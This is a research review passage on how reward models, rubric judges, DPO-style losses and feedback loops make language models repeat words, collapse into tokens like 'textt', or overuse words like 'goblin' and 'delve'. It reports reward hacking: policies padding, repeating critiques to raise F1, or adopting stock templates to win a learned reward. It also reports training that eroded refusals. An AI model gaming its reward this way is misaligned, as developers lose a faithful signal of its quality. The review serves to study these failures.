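This version puts the policy's own earlier replies into the context during training, so a habit in the first reply can raise its own probability in the second. The reward model can also penalize the repetition, which may counteract this effect. Credit assignment changes too, because all four replies share one advantage and a habit in a weak reply benefits from the other three. Because of these differences, a comparison with the single-reply runs can't isolate self-conditioning. The published curves for these runs also show scores, not how often replies began with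 "Okay".

The list of 13 penalized habits includes openings that praise or reassure the patient and a stock closing question about whether there is anything else to discuss, but not filler openings like "Okay". This is slight evidence for a speculative explanation, that the reward model did penalize a word repeated from one reply to the next and the policy shifted to openings that vary more. Counting openings by turn would be an easy way to check this.

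### Retraining the reward model on its own mistakes

Baldo and colleagues also used the penalties and rollouts to build a corrected reward model for the counselling task. They collected about 15,000 new pairs of responses from their rollouts. In each pair, the preferred response matched no penalty and scored in the top quarter, while the rejected response matched at least one penalty. They added these pairs to the original 30,000 or so training examples, trained a new reward model and started again.

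Policies trained on the new model overoptimized it too. The benchmark score rose and fell as before, but most of the resulting habits were different. Several were the opposite of padding, and the penalty writer now reported one-word replies such as "Night." and generic sign-offs with hardly any content. This looks like the overcorrection for length that Fein and colleagues found in newer reward models. Some old habits survived, including asking several questions at once and restating the patient's words before a question.

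Both reward models judged about 78.5% of test pairs correctly, so accuracy did not reveal any change. The researchers' choice of new pairs may have limited the benefit, because the preferred responses all had high scores from the old reward model and could pass on its other errors. One round of correction was not enough in this experiment, which leaves open whether repeated rounds, as in the iterative training that Ziegler and colleagues used, would work better.

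### Rubrics and critiques

A written rubric has explicit criteria, unlike a learned preference, but those criteria can still omit repetition. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, the judge is a frozen copy of the small Qwen model being trained. It judges stories on 13 criteria, including plot, character, dialogue and originality, but none of them mentions repeated phrases.

When the whole rubric was a fixed target, the reward rose nearly to its maximum, but the policy's win rate against its initial version levelled off at 55–65%. Under this scheme, the policy repeated phrases more often and inserted stray tokens into its stories. Its entropy fell to 73% of the initial value, and the researchers regard both problems as symptoms of this decline.

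In their own method, the judge instead compares rollouts in pairs, and a rollout's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. They also add the criteria one at a time, every 100 steps, and always give the newest one half the weight. They chose this interval because, when they trained policies on single criteria, performance on the criterion kept improving but overall quality peaked at about step 100 and then declined, a small-scale version of the overoptimization curve. Under the full method, entropy stayed at 93% of its initial value, and three professional annotators preferred the resulting stories to the starting model's in 70.5% of comparisons.

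Repetition also fell well below the starting model's level, which is surprising because less repetition wasn't among the criteria and the entropy hardly changed. Direct comparison may expose tired phrasing that an absolute grade would not reflect. The researchers report repetition only for the starting model, the fixed rubric and the full method, so we can't tell whether the pairwise reward or the changing criteria caused the drop, or how much of it came through self-conditioning.

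Adding a KL penalty to the full method lowered its win rate against the starting model from 73.9% to 50.5%, removing nearly all the benefit of training.

The way a reward counts points can also lead to repetition. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to judge pairs of responses and explain their choices in written critiques. Part of the reward depended on how well the critique matched a human-written one. The researchers first measured this match by recall, the share of the human's points that the model also made. Extra points can never lower recall, so the model learned to make far too many.

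They then switched to the F1 score, which balances recall against precision, the share of the model's points that match the person's. In long runs, the model began to repeat identical critiques. Its responses became very long, and the reward for critiques rose while the reward for choosing the right response fell.

An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose the person makes two points and the model makes two, one of which matches. Precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5, so the critique gets no reward, because it has to score above 0.5. If the model repeats the matching point and the scorer counts it as a third point, precision rises to 0.67 and F1 to 0.57, and the critique gets the reward. The repetition itself brings the reward, as in the worked example with a bonus for every occurrence.

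Wang and colleagues responded by instructing the scoring model to check for repeated arguments before it measures the match. They give no figures for the effect. They describe the problem in a brief note on lessons from the experiments and don't rule out ordinary loops, which would also fill a long response with identical critiques. Continuing a few unfinished responses with the model's earlier weights, as Pipis and colleagues did for reasoning loops, would have helped to distinguish ordinary loops from repetition learned from the reward.

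### A stock opening and a loop

Templates can appear even when researchers limit how far the policy may move. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) studied whether a lie detector can keep training from encouraging deception. They trained Llama and Qwen models of many sizes on a learned reward, adjusting the KL penalty throughout to keep the divergence near a fixed target. They then asked GPT-4o to look for odd tokens and stock phrasing in batches of responses.

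The Llama models had only mild problems. Their responses tended to begin with "Certainly" or end by offering additional information, and odd tokens were rare. The smallest Qwen model, with 0.6 billion parameters, began nearly all its responses with "Unfortunately", continued with a phrase such as "I must inform you", and then followed with "However".

Many of these responses were truthful, so the template was not used only to deceive. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model had found a style that earns a high reward whatever the content. This is plausible, but the policy had first learned to imitate the preferred responses in the dataset, and some of the template may come from that stage. Scoring the same response with and without its opening would test whether the reward contributed. As with "Okay", earlier words in the response can't explain the first word, but they could explain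 the phrases that follow. A sentence that starts with "Unfortunately" makes an admission more likely, which in turn makes a "However" more likely.

*Manifold Percolation* (Tong, 2025) reports a much more severe failure. Tong trained TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on film reviews with a reward for sentiment. A published sample from after 300 steps of PPO reads like an ordinary review until the middle of a sentence, then repeats "ARCHAR" to the end. Tong also reports output of the form "Good good good".

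A second run included an extra penalty for samples that cluster more tightly, or spread more widely, than the original model's. Another network converts each text into a point in space, and the penalty is based on how close together these points lie. This run's sample continues the same review in normal English. The policy trained without the penalty had the higher reward, which Tong interprets as reward hacking.

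That interpretation makes sense for "Good good good", because a sentiment score could easily rise with each repetition of a positive word. It is less convincing for "ARCHAR", which has no obvious sentiment and appears in a review that is mostly complaints. Tong doesn't give the reward for that text, so the higher average may come from other samples.

Self-reinforcement in frozen models also produces the same sudden change from normal prose to an endless string. Training may have damaged the model enough for it to generate one strange token, which then led it to continue the string once it was in the context. The case shows that generation collapse can follow training on a learned score, but a single sample from each run isn't enough to tell which of the two explanations is right.

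### Repetition when the reward checks only answers

Rewards that depend only on a correct answer are a useful comparison because they don't score style. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, found that models trained this way still repeat themselves. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to solve mathematics problems in one attempt, then let it try again after each wrong answer, for up to five attempts. In about 70% of the cases where all five attempts failed, the model had given exactly the same answer every time.

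They also compared existing models before and after this kind of training, by the share of answers across repeated attempts that were new.

| Model size and training method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters, GRPO | 34.0% | 24.3% |
| 1.5 billion parameters, Dr. GRPO | 38.0% | 15.4% |
| 7 billion parameters, PPO | 57.6% | 51.7% |
| 32 billion parameters, DAPO | 78.0% | 65.7% |

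Dr. GRPO and DAPO are variants of GRPO. The share fell for every model, by very different amounts.

A model can repeat an answer without copying it from the context. If q(y) is the probability of answer y, the chance that two independent attempts give the same answer is the sum of q(y)² over all answers. Liu and colleagues note that this is at least exp(−H), where H is the entropy of the answers in nats. Two attempts therefore match at least about 14% of the time when the entropy is 2, and at least about 61% of the time when it is 0.5. Training that concentrates probability on fewer answers makes repetition more common, even if earlier attempts have no effect on later ones.

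This kind of repetition can occur without a faulty reward or self-conditioning. But if the attempts were independent, a single wrong answer would need a probability of about 93% at each attempt to come up five times in a row 70% of the time. A model that also tends to copy its previous answer could reach the same figure with a less concentrated distribution over answers. One could measure the contribution of copying by comparing how often answers agree when the earlier attempt is in the context and when it isn't.

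To fix this, the researchers trained the policy on repeated attempts. After a wrong answer, the policy received only a message such as "try again", with its earlier attempts still in the context. The reward for a correct answer shrank with each attempt, and the researchers subtracted a penalty proportional to the share of attempts that repeated an earlier answer. The share of new answers rose from 80% to over 90% during training, and the success rate within five attempts was up to 14% higher than with single-attempt training.

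Some of these experiments vary how much of its own history the policy has in context during training. Liu and colleagues trained policies with one, five or ten attempts per problem and tested them all with five. Training with five attempts gave the best results. Including the "try again" message in training raised the peak success rate by more than 8%. For both comparisons, they report success but not repetition. Where they do report repetition, it falls, but the reward also penalizes it, so the fall could come from the penalty, from practice with earlier mistakes in the context, or from both.

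None of these runs varies the reward and the policy's exposure to its own text independently. The counselling experiments come close, since they include single-reply and four-reply training, each with and without penalties. But the four-reply version also changes the credit assignment, and the published results don't show how much one "Okay" raises the chance of another at different points in training. If the researchers kept their checkpoints, they could measure this without new runs. They could give each checkpoint a context containing an earlier reply, with or without "Okay" at the start, and count how often the next reply begins with "Okay".

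## Training on ranked responses without a separate reward model

DPO and related methods have no separate reward model for the policy to exploit, but some of them still make a model produce degenerate text, in the worst cases one token repeated endlessly. This happens because the training loss compares responses with one another and barely restricts the probability of any single response.

### The loss depends only on differences

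In DPO, a response's score is β times the change in its log-probability from the reference model. The loss depends only on the gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses, so adding the same number to both doesn't change it. This is harmless in a reward model, but in DPO a fall in both scores means both responses have become less likely. If β is 0.1 and training lowers the log-probability of the preferred response by 10 nats and the rejected response by 30, their scores fall by 1 and 3. The loss improves from 0.69 to 0.13, although the model is now about 22,000 times less likely to write the preferred response.

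The lost probability must go to other responses. The loss has no term for responses outside the training pairs, and a response made of one repeated token is unlikely to be in any of those pairs.

### Where the lost probability goes

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call it likelihood displacement when the average log-probability of preferred responses falls while the loss improves. They produced it with a single prompt and one-token answers. When they trained the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most.

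Before its last step, the network summarizes the context in a list of numbers, the hidden state h. Every token v has a vector w_v, and the product w_v · h is the token's logit, a raw score that the model converts into a probability. Training on this pair pushes h in the direction of w_No − w_Never, so the logits rise most for tokens whose vectors point that way. Because "No" and "Never" have similar meanings, the subtraction cancels much of what their vectors share, and the remaining difference can point towards "Yes".

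Displacement can cause harm without making text degenerate. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs in which both responses were usually refusals. Its refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Training only on the 5% of pairs whose two responses had the least similar hidden states prevented the fall. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) reports severe displacement for many preferred summaries after one pass through the data, and less displacement with a modified loss.

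*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) describes a squeezing effect that is more closely connected to repetition. Lowering the probability of a rejected token moves probability mainly to whichever token was already the most likely. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30%, 9% and 1%, and the last one is rejected. A training step of size 1 on the logits lowers the rejected token's logit by 0.99 and raises each of the others by its own probability (0.60, 0.30 and 0.09). The new probabilities are 68.3%, 25.3%, 6.2% and 0.2%. The rejected token lost less than one percentage point, but the most likely token gained about eight, mostly from the two tokens in between.

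The effect is strongest when the rejected response was unlikely to begin with, as often happens when people or other models wrote the training responses. Ren and Sutherland tested it on Pythia and Qwen models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. At each position in a preferred response, they recorded the log-probability of the model's most likely next token. The sum of these values over the response rose from −113 to −63 during eight passes of DPO, while none of the other kinds of response they tracked became more likely.

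Ren and Sutherland suggest that this concentration of probability could explain why models repeat phrases after preference training. The link is plausible, because the concentration makes sampled text more like greedy text, which loops far more often. Their experiment supports the concentration itself, but they did not count repetitions in the models they trained, so they did not test its effect on loops.

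Their remedy is to train the model to imitate both the preferred and the rejected responses before DPO, so that the rejected ones are no longer so unlikely. After four passes of DPO, ChatGPT judged this version better than ordinary training in 69% of comparisons, and Claude did in 60%. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) instead changes the optimizer, because its analysis traces squeezing to errors that grow quickly in directions where the loss curves sharply.

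### Near-perfect ranking and collapsed text

Squeezing favours tokens to which the model already assigns high probability, but Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) found in *ECHO* a collapse onto tokens to which the model had assigned extremely low probability.

In one experiment, Llama-2-7B was trained on 5,383 lists of four responses about driving, ranked by the severity of the physical consequences. The loss trains the model to score each response above all those ranked below it. A response's score is its average log-probability per token, computed without a reference model. The trained model gave the best response the highest score on 99.5% of 600 new lists. But when it generated its own text after only 504 training steps, 96% of its samples degenerated, nearly all into repetitions of the meaningless token "textt".

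Li and colleagues repeated the training on 17 base models with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters. Fourteen collapsed within six times the original number of steps. Twelve of these ended up repeating a single token, while Qwen2.5-14B cycled through forms of "collision" and Gemma-2-9B through forms of "crash". The driving data may explain those two words, but Llama-2 also collapsed, repeating "Conf", when trained on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset.

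### A shift shared by every position

To find the cause, the researchers compared hidden states before and after training. At each position, they split the change into a part common to all positions, which they call the common-mode offset, and a remainder specific to that position. This offset pointed in almost the same direction for different prompts, and in a similar direction for preferred and rejected responses.

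If b is the offset, the logit of token v becomes

w_v · (h + b) = w_v · h + w_v · b

The last term doesn't depend on the context, so the offset raises the same tokens everywhere. Suppose the most likely token normally leads "textt" by 20 nats, which makes "textt" about two billionths as likely. If the offset raises "textt" by 25 nats relative to that token, "textt" becomes about 148 times as likely as that token. The researchers call the result a vocabulary well, and they call the ratio of the relative increase to the original lead the dose, here 25/20 = 1.25. A token can overtake the one that normally leads only when the dose exceeds 1. In 510 snapshots from training, no well token was the most likely token at a majority of positions while the median dose was below 1.

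The offset hardly affects the loss because it lowers the scores of preferred and rejected responses by nearly the same amount. In the driving run, adding it to the original model's hidden states lowered the preferred response's score by 65.1 nats per token and the rejected responses' average by 65.2. Raising the probability of an unrelated token at every position lowers the rejected responses' scores, as the loss requires, and the loss barely penalizes the similar drop for preferred responses. Tokens with unusually long vectors gain the most from a given offset, and in many models these are rare fragments such as "textt".

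### Keeping, hiding, injecting and removing the offset

A shared shift could simply accompany the collapse, so Li and colleagues tested its causal role in four ways.

They first added parts of the learned change to the original model's hidden states. Adding only the offset made the well token the most likely one at almost every position of the rejected responses, while adding only the position-specific remainder rarely did.

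Subtracting the offset from the hidden states before scoring the rejected responses hid it from the loss during training. Raising one token's probability at every position then no longer lowered those scores. In the Llama-2 run, the offset vector remained nearly as long, but it turned away from individual tokens and did not create a well.

Adding the trained offset to the original model made it produce the well token, "textt", on every held-out prompt. Random shifts of the same length had no such effect. Deleting the part of the offset that pointed toward "textt" made the model collapse onto a different token, so the failure doesn't depend on anything special about "textt".

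Finally, they removed the offset's effect on the logits of the collapsed model while it generated text greedily.

| What they subtracted | Degenerate texts |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% |
| The well token's added logit | 22% |
| Half of the offset's effect on all tokens | 0% |
| All of the offset's effect | 7% |

Suppressing the well token alone is less effective because another token that the offset favours can take its place. The repaired model wrote normal text, but not in the intended answer format, which it had never learned. These tests are strong evidence that the offset causes the collapse, because the researchers could both create and stop the collapse by changing only the offset.

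### Why ordinary DPO does not collapse

A ranking loss pushes two responses apart until the gap between them is large enough, and the required gap varies greatly between losses. Li and colleagues treat a scaled gap (the gap multiplied by β) of 5 as the stopping point, where the push has fallen to about 1% of its strength at a tie. Their loss averages over tokens and uses a β of 0.12, so the gap must reach 5/0.12, or about 42 nats per token. DPO sums the log-probabilities of all tokens, so with a β of 0.1 and responses averaging 182 tokens, it needs 5/(0.1 × 182), or about 0.3 nats per token.

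SimPO, another widely used method, falls between the two. It also averages over tokens and uses no reference model, but its usual settings require a gap of only 2.4 nats. The table shows results for Llama-2-7B on UltraFeedback. The last column gives the share of prompts on which a reward model scored the trained model's sample above the original model's. The SimPO runs trained all the weights, while the others trained only a small set of added weights.

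| Loss | Relative training length | Required gap per token | Dose | Degenerate samples | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token ranking | 1 | 42 | 1.92 | 99% | 25% |
| Per-token ranking with a reference model | 1 | 42 | 1.91 | 99% | 26% |
| SimPO | 1 | 2.4 | 0.33 | 0.7% | 10% |
| SimPO | 3 | 2.4 | 1.29 | 80% | 7% |
| DPO | 1 | 0.3 | 0.08 | 3% | 68% |
| DPO | 3 | 0.3 | 0.12 | 1% | 66% |

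Adding a reference model to the per-token loss made almost no difference, so something other than the reference model protects DPO. In SimPO's shorter run, few samples repeat themselves, but many turn into strings of unrelated words, which a count of repeated phrases does not detect.

Most of these runs started from base models, whereas developers usually apply preference training after supervised fine-tuning. When the researchers started from a public fine-tuned version of Llama-3-8B and used SimPO's official settings, no well appeared, even in the longer run. Quality still suffered. The reward model scored 63% of samples above the starting model's after the shorter run, but only 34% after the longer one. Complete collapse is therefore well established for losses that require a large gap, but less likely in a standard pipeline.

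Ranking accuracy gives no warning of either problem. Across 17 runs on UltraFeedback, models that ranked new responses more accurately tended to write text that the reward model scored lower, with a rank correlation of −0.78. The offset is a better signal. In seven of nine models, the future well token was among the eight tokens that the offset raised most before that token took over, in one case 1,200 steps earlier.

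### The remedy

Hiding the offset prevents a well in some runs but leaves a large shift in the model. Li and colleagues therefore also penalized the offset's length, its largest effect on any token, or both. For the driving data, they kept a term that trains the model to imitate the best response.

They tested this on four base models, training each for at least as long as it had previously taken to collapse. None formed a well within three times the original number of steps. About 2–12% of samples still degenerated, and the models ordered 94–96% of new pairs correctly. In Llama-2, three alternatives that act on response probabilities rather than the offset itself left 71–81% of the lost probability on one token.

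When training ran six times as long as before, the lost probability in two OLMo models went to punctuation and early endings instead. Also penalizing the position-specific remainder solved this for OLMo-3, but OLMo-2 began to cycle through the forms of a word.

On UltraFeedback, the reward model scored the full remedy's samples higher than the original model's on 65% of prompts. The figure was 64% for the imitation term without offset control and 66–68% for DPO, so a developer who can use ordinary DPO gains little from the remedy. The remedy is more useful for ranked lists, because training on whole lists mostly preserved the correct order among the rejected driving responses, while training on pairs tended to reverse it.

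### How much of the collapse needs self-conditioning

The first "textt" can appear without an earlier one. Li and colleagues measured the well on existing responses, where the model predicted each next token from text it had not written. The well token was already the most likely next token at most positions. A constant push on the logits toward one token can make a model repeat it forever, even if no occurrence affects the next. The tic in the worked example is different because self-reinforcement accounts for most of its spread.

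Self-reinforcement may still worsen the collapse after it begins. In the earlier experiments on frozen models, even random strings became more probable when the context repeated them, so a page of "textt" probably adds to the offset's effect. The removal test can't show whether this happens, because it started from clean prompts and the repetition never started. A better test would fill the context with copies of "textt", subtract the offset and check whether the model keeps repeating the word.

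Some results suggest that the text the model generates also matters. In OLMo-2-7B, one token took 89.6% of the lost probability on rejected responses, but only 21% of the model's samples counted as degenerate. Part of this difference may come from failures that the repetition measure misses. In other cases the well appears only after an answer has ended, so the model can write the whole answer before reaching it.

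When SimPO's offset was added by itself to the original Llama-2, it was too weak to make one token the most likely in every context, yet the samples that failed fell into ordinary loops. A weak offset may start a repetition that self-conditioning then sustains. Nobody has measured the effects of the offset and self-conditioning separately.

### Training a model towards and away from repetition

If models can already loop before preference training, that training might only change how readily they do it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on 23 models in *Rewriting or Reweighting?* In each model, they found 20 to 61 internal units, similar to the repetition neurons of earlier work, whose activity distinguishes repetitive text from other text. Amplifying these units increased repetition in every model.

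The researchers then trained Llama-3.1-8B towards and away from repetition, using supervised fine-tuning, DPO, or both in that order. They measured how much the main pattern of activity behind repetition still overlapped with its counterpart in the original model. An overlap of 1 means the two patterns occupy the same directions, and 0 means they occupy entirely different ones. The repetition rate is the share of three-character sequences that repeat an earlier one, so even normal text scores above zero.

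| Training | Intended change in repetition | Overlap with original pattern | Repetition rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | More | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Fine-tuning | Less | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| DPO | More | 0.96 | 0.40 |
| DPO | Less | 0.92 | 0.43 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | More | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | Less | 0.60 | 0.56 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning tends to rewrite a model's internal patterns, while reward optimization mostly changes how often or how strongly the model uses the ones it already had. The reward optimization in these runs was DPO, so the experiment provides little evidence about training against a separate reward model.

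The overlap after DPO may be high simply because DPO changed very little. Its learning rate was 20 times lower than in fine-tuning, and it ran for 60 steps, compared with 100 or 600 for fine-tuning. The model trained towards repetition ended up slightly less repetitive than the one trained away from it. The researchers acknowledge that DPO's effects were modest on all their measures and that the results support preservation of the pattern more directly than reweighting.

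The best evidence for reweighting comes from DPO after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on repetitive text produced a repetition rate of 0.72, and DPO then raised it to 0.94, so preference training can strongly amplify repetition that a model has already learned. Even here, the pattern moved further from the original, with the overlap falling from 0.69 to 0.60. When DPO instead made the model assign less probability to repetitive text, the repetition rate in its output still rose from 0.37 to 0.56.

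The "textt" collapse only partly fits the idea of an inherited mechanism. Li and colleagues' control run, which used supervised fine-tuning alone, also produced a shared offset, but that offset raised no token's logit by more than 3.4. The ranking loss directed the shift towards particular tokens and made it strong enough to overcome original gaps of typically 17 to 39 nats. A loss that requires a large enough gap can therefore create a repetition that the original model would almost never have produced.

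## Words and phrases that spread in released models

In April 2026, OpenAI published an explanation of why its models kept mentioning goblins. This is the best-documented verbal tic in any released model because the company could examine its own rewards, rollouts and training data. Outside researchers can often show that later training made a word more common, but they can seldom show whether a reward or the example responses caused the increase.

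### Goblins in ChatGPT

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI began to check for specific verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. The words mostly appeared in harmless metaphors, and the increase did not look alarming at the time.

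Mentions of "goblin" became much more common with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis found that they were concentrated in responses that used Nerdy, one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose for the model. Nerdy added standing instructions to be an enthusiastic and playful mentor. It accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". Per response, that is about 78 times the rate in the rest of ChatGPT.

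The instructions explain part of this difference, since asking for playful language makes playful metaphors more likely. But the creatures also seemed to become more common from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected the training behind the personality. The company used its coding agent, Codex, to help compare rollouts that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with rollouts on the same task that contained neither. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the rollouts with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. A reward unaffected by the words would do so in about half.

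Playful answers probably mention goblins more often, so this comparison can't show whether the reward favoured the word itself or only the playful style it was supposed to favour. OpenAI also doesn't give the size of the difference in reward, so the theory can't predict how far the word should have spread.

The word could spread in either case, but the right remedy depends on which one applies. If the reward favours playfulness in general, banning "goblin" could lead the model to overuse another playful word instead.

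### Spread beyond the Nerdy personality

OpenAI applied the reward only to rollouts with the Nerdy instructions, but found that mentions of the creatures rose during training by nearly the same relative proportion with and without those instructions.

Shifting the word's logit by a similar amount in every context would have this effect. Adding a constant to a rare word's logit multiplies its probability by nearly the same factor, whatever the starting probability. If the factor is five, a probability of 1 in 1,000 under one prompt rises to about 5 in 1,000, and a probability of 1 in 100,000 under another rises to 5 in 100,000. The shared offset behind the "textt" collapse works this way, although nobody has reported looking for one in OpenAI's models.

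A different reward that applied in both conditions could also produce parallel growth. The audit makes this less likely, but only a training run without the Nerdy reward could rule it out, and OpenAI doesn't report one.

OpenAI also describes a feedback loop that can carry a tic into later models:

1. A reward favours a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded examples contain a distinctive word.
3. The word appears more often in rollouts.
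4. Developers use some of these rollouts for supervised fine-tuning.
5. The model produces the word even more readily.

OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin", which is direct evidence for the fourth step. OpenAI also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tic words, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate. It gives no counts, so the contribution of these examples is unknown. A model that imitated the examples perfectly would use the words only as often as the examples do. For the words to keep becoming more common, something must also favour them when the model generates new rollouts or when developers select them.

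### The fixes and their effects

OpenAI made four changes, which act at different points in the loop.

| Change | What it affects | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Retiring the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026 | The instructions ChatGPT receives | Mentions fell in GPT-5.4 Thinking |
| Removing the reward that favoured creatures | Later reinforcement learning | None given |
| Filtering creature words out of training data | Later training on examples | None given |
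| Adding an instruction to Codex's developer prompt | GPT-5.5's context in Codex | No figure given |

Retiring the Nerdy personality did not change the model's weights. If the model then mentioned goblins to former Nerdy users at the same rate as to everyone else, mentions would fall by about two-thirds.

GPT-5.5 still had the habit because its training began before OpenAI found the cause. It never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did without it, so the habit no longer depended on the instructions that had first encouraged it. OpenAI employees noticed the goblins as soon as they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, and the company added an instruction to suppress mentions of the creatures. It also published a command that launches Codex without this instruction, for users who want the creatures.

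The case is good evidence that training can amplify a word across model versions, but weaker evidence about the exact cause, because OpenAI changed several things and did not publish results for a later model trained with both the reward and the data corrected.

OpenAI did not measure repetition within a response, so a rise in mentions of goblins could mean that more answers mention them once or that the same number of answers mention them several times. Self-reinforcement within a response would matter only in the second case. OpenAI also did not report whether mentioning a goblin in one reply makes another mention more likely in the next.

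### Human feedback and the word "delve"

The best-known overused word is "delve", which suddenly became common in scientific abstracts after the release of ChatGPT. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, identified 21 such words. Each became far more common in biomedical abstracts between 2020 and 2024 for no obvious reason, and ChatGPT-3.5 used each more often than people did in abstracts for the same papers.

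The researchers first looked for the source in text that might resemble the training data. The words were much rarer in Wikipedia, news and older scientific abstracts than in ChatGPT's output. They were also not especially common in any regional variety of English, which counts against the popular idea that "delve" came from the dialect of the people who rated responses. But these collections only approximate OpenAI's data, and they don't include the example conversations used for fine-tuning.

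Juzek and Ward also measured how predictable the abstracts were to two versions of Llama 2. ChatGPT's abstracts were slightly less predictable than human ones to the base version (1.633 against 1.616, where higher means less predictable), but more predictable to the chat version (0.886 against 1.051). The chat version's later training had evidently moved it towards ChatGPT's style. That training included both example responses and human feedback, so the comparison can't separate their effects. An experiment with human raters was inconclusive, partly because participants seemed wary of abstracts that opened with "delve".

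Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tried again with a larger experiment. They first had the base and instruction-tuned versions of a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model continue 9,853 abstracts. Use of "underscore" rose 29-fold, from 4.3 per million words in the base version to 124.9 in the tuned one.

They then prepared 30 pairs of abstracts, similar in length and content, with many of the words that the tuned model favoured in one version and few in the other. They excluded "delve" and other notorious examples. The raters came from countries in the Global South where English is widely used, because AI companies often recruit there. In 4,039 ratings, the raters chose the version with more of the favoured words 52.4% of the time.

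This experiment tests human preferences directly, which comparisons of model output can't do, but its result is fragile. The main significance test treats all ratings as independent, although each participant gave up to 20. A second analysis allows for differences between participants and between pairs. Its figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, which puts 52.4% only 1.5 standard errors above an even split.

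Even if the preference is real, it corresponds to a reward difference of only about 0.10 under the Bradley-Terry model. With a β of 0.1, that difference multiplies the odds of the favoured version by 2.6, which is much less than the increase for "underscore". The rest could come from a reward model that exaggerated the preference, as older ones did with length, or from the fine-tuning examples.

"Nuanced" fits the explanation badly. It had the largest relative increase of any word, from about one use in the base model's entire output to 51.4 per million words. Yet when the version with more favoured words contained "nuanced", participants chose it only 46.6% of the time. The researchers suggest that participants had come to dislike the word, which may not have been true of the people who rated responses for Llama.

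A three-way comparison can at least show which words a base model already overuses. In *Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts*, Juzek, Ming and Hernandez (2026) had base and instruction-tuned models from six families continue 42,000 biomedical abstracts published before ChatGPT. For each word, they recorded the share of 50-word passages that contained it in human text (H), base-model text (B) and tuned-model text (I). Their score for the effect of later training is

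min( I − H, I − B ) − max( 0, B − H )

Suppose a word appears in 5% of human passages, 6% of base-model passages and 15% of tuned-model passages. The tuned model's rate is 9 percentage points above the base model's, which is 1 point above the human rate. Subtracting the 1 from the 9 gives a score of 8.

On average, the share of passages containing "furthermore" was 7.7 percentage points higher for the tuned models than for people. The word's score was 7.5, so nearly all the excess appeared after base training. The tuned models overused "suggest" by 9.3 points, but the base models had already overused it by 9.6. Human feedback therefore would not explain why models overuse "suggest", although the word is a typical example of overuse.

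The score that Juzek and colleagues describe as a measure of preference learning also reflects training on example responses, since the tuned models had learned from both. It doesn't measure self-reinforcement, because a passage counts once however often it contains the word. The researchers also blocked repeated four-token sequences during generation and deleted loops afterwards.

### Phrases that correct or contrast

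Some tics are sentence patterns. In *Artificial Epanorthosis*, Boggia (2026) studied phrases that reject one description in favour of a grander one, such as "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation." Epanorthosis is the classical name for this kind of self-correction.

Boggia compared three Claude models with human writers in seven genres. In speeches, the models used such phrases 33.5 times per 10,000 words and the humans used them 14.9 times. In informal answers to questions, the models used them 1.3 times per 10,000 words and the humans 8.2 times. Neither difference would remain significant after a strict correction for testing seven genres, and the human speeches were at least a century old.

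Boggia attributes the overuse mainly to promotional writing in the training data and to raters' preference for emphatic answers. Left-to-right generation would then amplify the overuse, because a model can't delete a phrase before anyone reads it. The hypothesis is reasonable, but the measurements don't test it, because they include no base model, as Boggia acknowledges, and no experiment that changes the text already in the context.

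The evidence about "rather than" is much better. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) found that papers on natural language processing used the phrase about seven times as often in 2026 as in 2019. Two of the researchers judged a sample of uses without knowing the year. One found 11.5% of the 2026 uses annoying and the other 8.3%, and they found almost none of the 2019 uses annoying.

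They also had language models write papers from real titles and abstracts. The table gives the results for papers based on 2019 abstracts, using 200 abstracts for the OpenAI models and 45 from the same set for the other models. The developers of Tülu 3, an open model, published copies of it saved after each stage of training.

| Writer | "Rather than" per 1,000 words |
|---|---|
| The original human authors | 0.11 |
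| GPT-4o | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 1.62 |
| GPT-6-sol | 1.98 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.75 |
| Tülu 3 8B after supervised fine-tuning | 0.04 |
| Tülu 3 8B after DPO | 0.09 |
| Tülu 3 8B after reinforcement learning | 0.04 |

Zamaraeva and colleagues examined four preference datasets, controlling for length, to find out whether rewards favour the phrase "rather than". In the two datasets with human raters, responses containing the phrase had 37% and 24% higher odds of being preferred. In the two judged by language models, the differences were 9% and roughly zero. The responses also differed in other ways, so raters may like something that accompanies the phrase and not the phrase itself.

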